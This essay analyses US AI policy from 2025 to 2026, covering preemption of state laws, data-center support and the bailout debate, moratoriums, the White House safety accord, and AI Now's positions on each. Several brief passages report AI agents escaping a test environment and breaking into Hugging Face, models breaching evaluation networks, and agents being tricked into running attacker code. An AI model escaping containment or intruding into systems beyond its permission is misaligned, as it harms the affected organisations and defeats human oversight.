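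The companies had sent the White House their requests for the plan in March. OpenAI wanted relief from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, help with infrastructure, more government use of AI, and a copyright policy protecting its right to train models on published work. Google also asked for federal preemption of state laws, along with easier energy permits and copyright exceptions. Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chip exports, government testing of powerful models for security risks, and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027.

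The White House granted much of this. It promised faster permits, more electric power and wider government use of AI, and it told the Federal Trade Commission to review past investigations that might burden AI companies. It also kept a role for government testing, which Anthropic had wanted.

The AI companies did not get everything they wanted. The plan does not address copyright, although Trump said in a speech that day that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article they use. OpenAI and Google had wanted federal preemption of state AI laws, but the plan instead used federal funding to put pressure on states. The White House also proposed closing gaps in export controls and checking the location of advanced chips, while Nvidia wanted fewer restrictions on its sales to China. The rule on "woke AI" gave every company that sells language models to the government a new and rather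 vague duty.

The plan served the industry well, but there is little evidence that the industry wrote it. Companies disagreed about exports and testing, so no plan could have satisfied them all. Trump also had his own reasons to want fewer rules and more power plants. Overlap between the plan and a company's request shows that the company was pleased. *The real winners from Trump's 'AI action plan'?* (Kerr, 2025), published in the Guardian, reached roughly that conclusion. Kak's other prediction was more accurate. She told reporters on July 22 that whenever people asked about jobs, air, water or children, the answer would be "But what about China?", and the White House did put the race with its rivals in the plan's title.

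### The December order

Congress left preemption out of a second bill that autumn. A draft executive order against state AI laws leaked on November 20, and the White House seemed to put it on hold while lawmakers tried again, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). When they failed, Trump signed a version of it on December 11, titled "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence".

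He told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with laws on that list could lose some of their federal broadband money, which Cruz had also tried to use as leverage in June. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress. *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) reported that at the signing he said AI developers needed "a central source of approval". However, the federal government had no general approval process for AI models, and Trump was not proposing one.

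A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, because that takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. In *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), the law firm Gibson Dunn therefore expected the order to have little practical effect in the short and medium term and advised companies to assume that states would keep passing and enforcing AI laws. Colorado's attorney general had already threatened to sue. The privacy group EPIC objected in *Executive Order Outlines Concepts of Plan for AI Regulation* (2025) that Trump had set out no policy on AI beyond removing barriers and encouraging its use.

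AI Now has no known statement on the December order. In April 2026, the newest item on its list of announcements was from October 14, 2025, although its staff may have commented elsewhere. AI Now's objection to the ten-year ban also applies to the order, because Trump was again attacking state rules without a federal standard to replace them.

### Preemption in 2026

The campaign then moved back to Congress. Senator Blackburn, whose compromise with Cruz had collapsed in July, proposed a bill in December 2025 for a single national framework. On June 4, 2026, House members presented a bipartisan draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the target as state laws on the development of AI. That is much narrower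 than the 2025 ban and would probably spare most of the laws Kak had defended, which deal with how people use AI. The draft also includes federal provisions. It at least partly answers two of her main complaints, and AI Now is not known to have responded to it.

EPIC has publicly fought every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* explains that by late October 2026, the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law, and Colorado's AI law was being fought over in court.

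By 2026, the argument for a national rule had also gained supporters who wanted more regulation. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that Congress, not the states, must act decisively to control a technology so central to national security. AI Now's June 2025 reply warned about weak federal rules that block stronger state ones, so it does not really address this argument. A strict federal law would raise different questions, such as whether states should be free to add to it.

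The weak version may still be more likely. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute after the November 2026 elections, Londono (2026) noted in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the incoming Congress were keen on strict AI rules but would have to get any bill past Trump's veto. Londono sees this as an opening for light-touch regulation. If such a law also overrode state laws, it would be close to what AI Now's leaders warned against in June 2025.

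## Data centers, federal support and safety oversight, late 2025 to December 2026

On November 13, 2025, as Congress prepared to fight over preemption again, AI Now leaders Kak and Myers West argued in The Wall Street Journal that the public was already paying for the AI boom. The extract in AI Now's *You May Already Be Bailing Out the AI Business* says Washington was "already bailing out the AI industry with regulatory changes and public funds" that would protect companies if private investors pulled back.

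That week OpenAI backed away from a suggestion that the government guarantee financing for its data centers. Myers West called the suggestion "only the tip of the iceberg" in a Bluesky post.

### The bailout argument

In June, the AI Now Institute called federal support "akin to" a bailout, but by November it had dropped the qualifier. In its 2026 policy guide on data centers, it defines a bailout as support that a government gives a company or industry "to prevent its collapse". The federal support does not fit that definition well, because Trump's stated aim was to speed up an industry that was already growing fast. Myers West (2026) was more careful in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, telling the Senate Banking Committee on June 11 that a bailout was "arguably already underway".

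Her testimony is also more persuasive because most of it concerns future risks. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centers in the first quarter of 2026, 71 percent more than a year earlier, and expected to spend about $700 billion over the year. Big Tech companies used to pay for most of their data center spending out of revenue, but in 2025 they issued $121 billion in new debt. The bank Morgan Stanley expected AI borrowing worldwide to pass $500 billion in 2026. Some of the debt sits in special-purpose vehicles, separate legal entities whose borrowing does not appear on the tech company's balance sheet.

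AI companies also invest in and buy from one another. Nvidia, for example, announced a $100 billion investment in OpenAI, which was to install 10 gigawatts of data centers running on Nvidia's systems. OpenAI's deals with chipmakers and cloud companies total more than $1 trillion, so if its revenue fell short, Oracle, Microsoft and Nvidia would all suffer at once.

All of this is good reason to expect that someone will ask for a bailout, though none of it is one. Elizabeth Warren, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat, drew a similar lesson at the hearing, saying the public should not be "left holding the bag", according to the committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026).

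In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, the policy writer Anton Leicht suggests that looking too big to fail already helps OpenAI raise money, since large investors like assurances. He accepts requests that would help the whole industry, such as faster data-center permits, but worries when OpenAI seems to want special treatment, as it did with the guarantee. AI Now calls both kinds of help a bailout.

### Which measures put public money at risk

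In the guide, AI Now lists many measures as bailouts, including direct government investment in AI companies, tax breaks for data-center equipment, and the financial support that Trump proposed in his July 2025 permitting order. AI Now also counts the government's growing use of AI, its help with foreign sales, and a $1 billion federal loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which is to power Microsoft's data centers.

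The loan is the clearest case of public risk, because taxpayers lose money if the borrower cannot repay it. But the borrower is Constellation, the power company that owns the plant, and it could sell the electricity to someone else if Microsoft's demand collapsed. Government investments in AI companies also expose taxpayers to losses, though they bring a share of any gains. The permitting order could create far larger risks through loans and guarantees, but AI Now describes that support as proposed and says Congress could insist on approving the money first.

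The tax breaks cost the government money but don't insure any company against failure. Under the 2025 tax law, a company can deduct the full cost of data-center equipment in the year of purchase instead of over several years. The Treasury collects less tax now and more later, and other industries can use the same rule. A company needs taxable profits to benefit right away, so the rule helps Microsoft and Google more than a loss-making developer. This weakens the bailout argument but supports AI Now's older complaint that policy favors the biggest companies.

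Most of the other items shift little risk to taxpayers. An agency that buys a bad AI product wastes its money but does not cover the seller's investment losses. Approving chip sales to the Middle East or issuing a permit quickly costs the Treasury almost nothing, although the export program can also involve federal financing. A hasty permit may leave people who live near a data center with dirtier air or less water, which is a serious harm but not a bailout.

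Electricity customers may face more financial risk than taxpayers. When a utility builds power lines for a data center, it can spread the cost over everyone it serves. If the data center closes early or never opens, those customers keep paying for the lines.

### What AI Now wants instead

AI Now wants data centers to pay the full cost of the power plants and lines that serve them. It also wants Congress to repeal the tax breaks and announce that it will not rescue AI companies that fail. Any company that still received federal support would have to run on new renewable power at all hours and publish its water and energy use every month. It could not buy back its shares for a set period, and no executive could earn more than $5 million until strong public protections were in place. Regulators would have to check compliance using independent data, and a company that broke the terms would automatically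 have to repay money.

Few companies would accept federal money under these conditions. AI Now may intend this, since it says nobody should use the conditions to justify more funding.

AI Now's program goes far beyond restoring what Trump revoked. Biden had opened federal land to private data centers on certain conditions, but AI Now would ban them there. If Congress refused, AI Now would want any data centers on federal land to be publicly owned and reserved for public research.

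AI Now also criticizes the conditions in the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. It says many of them were not legally binding and that officials weakened them in practice. Companies with a long history of share buybacks could take the subsidies and continue buying back shares. If Biden's conditions were often unenforceable, the public lost less when Trump dropped them, which weakens the contrast that *Artificial Power* draws between the two presidents.

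AI Now's competition proposals deal most directly with concentrated power. They include barring cloud companies from the market for large AI models and stopping chip designers from investing in AI developers.

### Moratoriums and the People's AI Assembly

With little hope of winning such laws in Washington under Trump, AI Now put much of its effort into towns and states. Alli Finn's *The Data Center Storm* (2026), an April training for local campaigners, covered what drives data-center construction and how to oppose it. One slide reads "There is no AI without Big Tech." The local part of AI Now's guide recommends zoning limits and strict noise rules. The federal part calls for a ban on the secrecy agreements that developers sign with local governments. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center had such an agreement.

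Developers can get around local resistance by moving a project to a neighboring jurisdiction. AI Now says one project that met opposition in Memphis moved across the state line to Mississippi, where it still affected the same people's air and water. AI Now therefore supports a temporary national moratorium on new data centers, and cites a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to stop construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation.

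In July 2026, New York became the first US state to impose a data center moratorium (Riley, 2026, *New York becomes first US state to impose a data center moratorium*). Governor Kathy Hochul used an executive order to pause new projects that draw more than 50 megawatts, pending a review of their environmental effects. The legislature had already passed a stricter bill, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which would pause projects above 20 megawatts and set renewable-energy and labor standards for data centers above 5 megawatts. Supporters also wanted a law because a later governor could cancel Hochul's order.

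AI Now took up the bill at the People's AI Assembly, held with the media group More Perfect Union on October 19 at Webster Hall in New York City. The actress Ilana Glazer asked Mayor Zohran Mamdani whether he would push Hochul to sign, and he said yes. Yildirim (2026), in *Zohran Mamdani Backs Major Expansion of New York’s Data Center Moratorium*, described a line around the block and a crowd that booed a video of tech executives. Mamdani complained of a "complete abdication of federal law" on AI. He also said that talk of an arms race with China pushes "humanistic concern" aside. Kak and Myers West had made a similar point in Paris twenty months earlier.

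The assembly gave AI Now's argument a powerful ally, but the decision on the bill is Hochul's. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* that the bill was still on its way to her desk in early December. AI Now cannot claim much credit for the moratorium itself, which Hochul imposed three months before the event.

A moratorium could also work against AI Now's main aim. If nobody can build new data centers, the existing ones become more valuable, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google own many of them. AI Now wants a time limit and tougher antitrust enforcement, which would help, but it does not discuss in its guide the advantage a pause would give these companies.

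### Federal model reviews and self-regulation

Meanwhile, the Trump administration had started to check AI models again. In early June 2026, Trump signed an order creating a framework for the government to vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, according to Huamani in *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence*. Unlike Biden's reporting duty, the framework provided for a review before release, but participation was voluntary.

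Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, called the order "an important step in the right direction" but said voluntary frameworks were not enough (*FLI President on the White House Executive Order*, 2026). Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported an opposing complaint that Trump was preparing the ground for a licensing system while classifying the details.

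AI Now also objected to the secrecy. Aya Ibrahim, a former Biden official and a fellow at the institute, told The Dispatch in August that neither the framework nor the government's evaluations were public. In AI Now's extract, she says people therefore "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks" companies have to meet. The criticism is fair, and much of it also applies to the confidential reports companies filed under Biden. Some secrecy is necessary when the tests concern weapons or cyberattacks, but the government could publish who takes part, what kinds of risk it tests for and what happens when a model fails.

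Public alarm about AI grew in September, after OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and a former Anthropic researcher issued a widely reported warning. AI Now's staff responded by demanding binding rules and by attacking the warnings of human extinction that had helped create the demand for rules.

Khlaaf argued in Nature that AI companies should face independent oversight and real penalties, as airlines and banks do. She told The Intercept that letting companies judge life-and-death risks in their own products was a "subversion of democratic processes". According to the AI Now Institute's press list, Kak wanted "a structure that doesn't rely on this industry's permission to do its job".

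Khlaaf complained that claims about extinction could not be tested and called them "fear-mongering", saying she worried much more about unreliable AI in critical settings. She said ordinary security engineering would have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face well before they reached its data. Kak said the doomsday warnings let AI companies pose as the only ones able to solve problems they had created. Her colleague Boyan Milanov wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the industry's calls for regulation were attempts to set its own standards.

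Milanov's suspicion has some precedent, as AI Now's account of the face-recognition laws showed. But a company's interest in a warning does not make it false, and groups outside the industry, including the Future of Life Institute, issue such warnings too. Khlaaf's point about security also supports these warnings. If ordinary precautions would have stopped the agents, then a leading company failed to take them with a system that could break into another company. Kak herself said the turmoil had opened a "really important policy opportunity".

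### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump responded to the alarm by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. The accord contains four voluntary commitments and provides for internal and external reviews. Trump told reporters, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

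The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies accepted those listed by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company must set up an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same date. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

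AI Now has no known statement on the accord or the deadlines. Its press list for the four weeks after the signing has no item about the accord, though Myers West discussed AI regulation on C-SPAN's Washington Journal on October 8 and may have mentioned it there. Her colleagues had made their position clear enough in September. Outside auditors would meet part of Khlaaf's demand for independent checks, but she would not be satisfied if companies hired their own auditors and faced no penalties. Tom Wheeler (2026) made a similar objection in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, written for the Brookings Institution, a think tank. He wrote that the accord leaves companies free to decide how far their own oversight goes.

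"Deregulation" was a poor summary of Trump's policy by late 2026, because the government was reviewing models before release and pressing companies to meet safety deadlines, neither of which it had done in January 2025. AI Now's best answer is that Trump brought back supervision without making it mandatory. A company that misses a deadline in the accord breaks no law and faces only embarrassment and perhaps an angry president.

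The government's material support also continued. On the day Trump signed the safety accord, he backed a rapid expansion of data centers despite local opposition, as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported. Nothing made this support depend on the accord, which fits AI Now's claim about missing conditions better than the week of Stargate did.

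### Does AI work, and does it pay?

*Artificial Power* also relied on the claims that AI had no profitable uses and often failed at basic tasks. One chapter, *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, describes a market that seemed to be driven more by "FOMO", the fear of missing out, than by "sound business decisions".

The claim about profit is now half right. Customers want OpenAI's product, but the company has not shown that it can sell it for more than it costs. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported that November. Myers West acknowledged in June that AI revenues were "quickly growing", but said companies were selling below cost.

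AI Now also argues that companies are forcing AI on customers to justify their spending. One of its experts told CBS News, in an extract on the institute's website, that the push continued "no matter whether the demand is there". Uber's experience, which Myers West cited at a Senate hearing, is mixed evidence for this claim. The company used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, which suggests that its staff found plenty of uses for AI, but its chief operating officer said the spending was not producing useful features for customers. Randomized trials and large surveys are better evidence than one company's experience. At the same hearing, Rinehart (2026), in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, pointed to studies of both kinds in fields such as customer support, software and legal analysis.

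The claim about basic tasks has held up less well. Khlaaf called Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model "a marketing post". In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of Mythos was the first model to beat its small, weakly defended practice network. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest network in every completed run, though there were no live defenders to stop them. AI still makes serious mistakes. In July, AI Now's researchers tricked AI agents that were checking code for security flaws into running an attacker's code. But AI Now's guide still calls the technology "largely unproven", which is no longer a fair description.

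These changes weaken the bailout argument most, because it depends on the industry being unable to cover its costs. It would lose much of its force if OpenAI and its rivals became profitable. A moratorium is also harder to defend if it delays something useful.

The argument about concentrated power does not depend on AI failing. Brennan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the public could not hold the industry accountable without confronting the power of its largest companies, which grows if their products work. Myers West had moved toward this argument by June 2026, when she told senators that the harms could come "especially if things go exactly as the industry intends". She cited a forecast that much of AI's contribution to economic growth would go to Nvidia and other chipmakers as profit.

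The revocation also matters more as models become more capable. It ended the requirement to report safety tests, which covered models that could automate cyberattacks. AI Now expressed little regret about losing that requirement, but the danger of such attacks was easier to dismiss in January 2025 than it is now.
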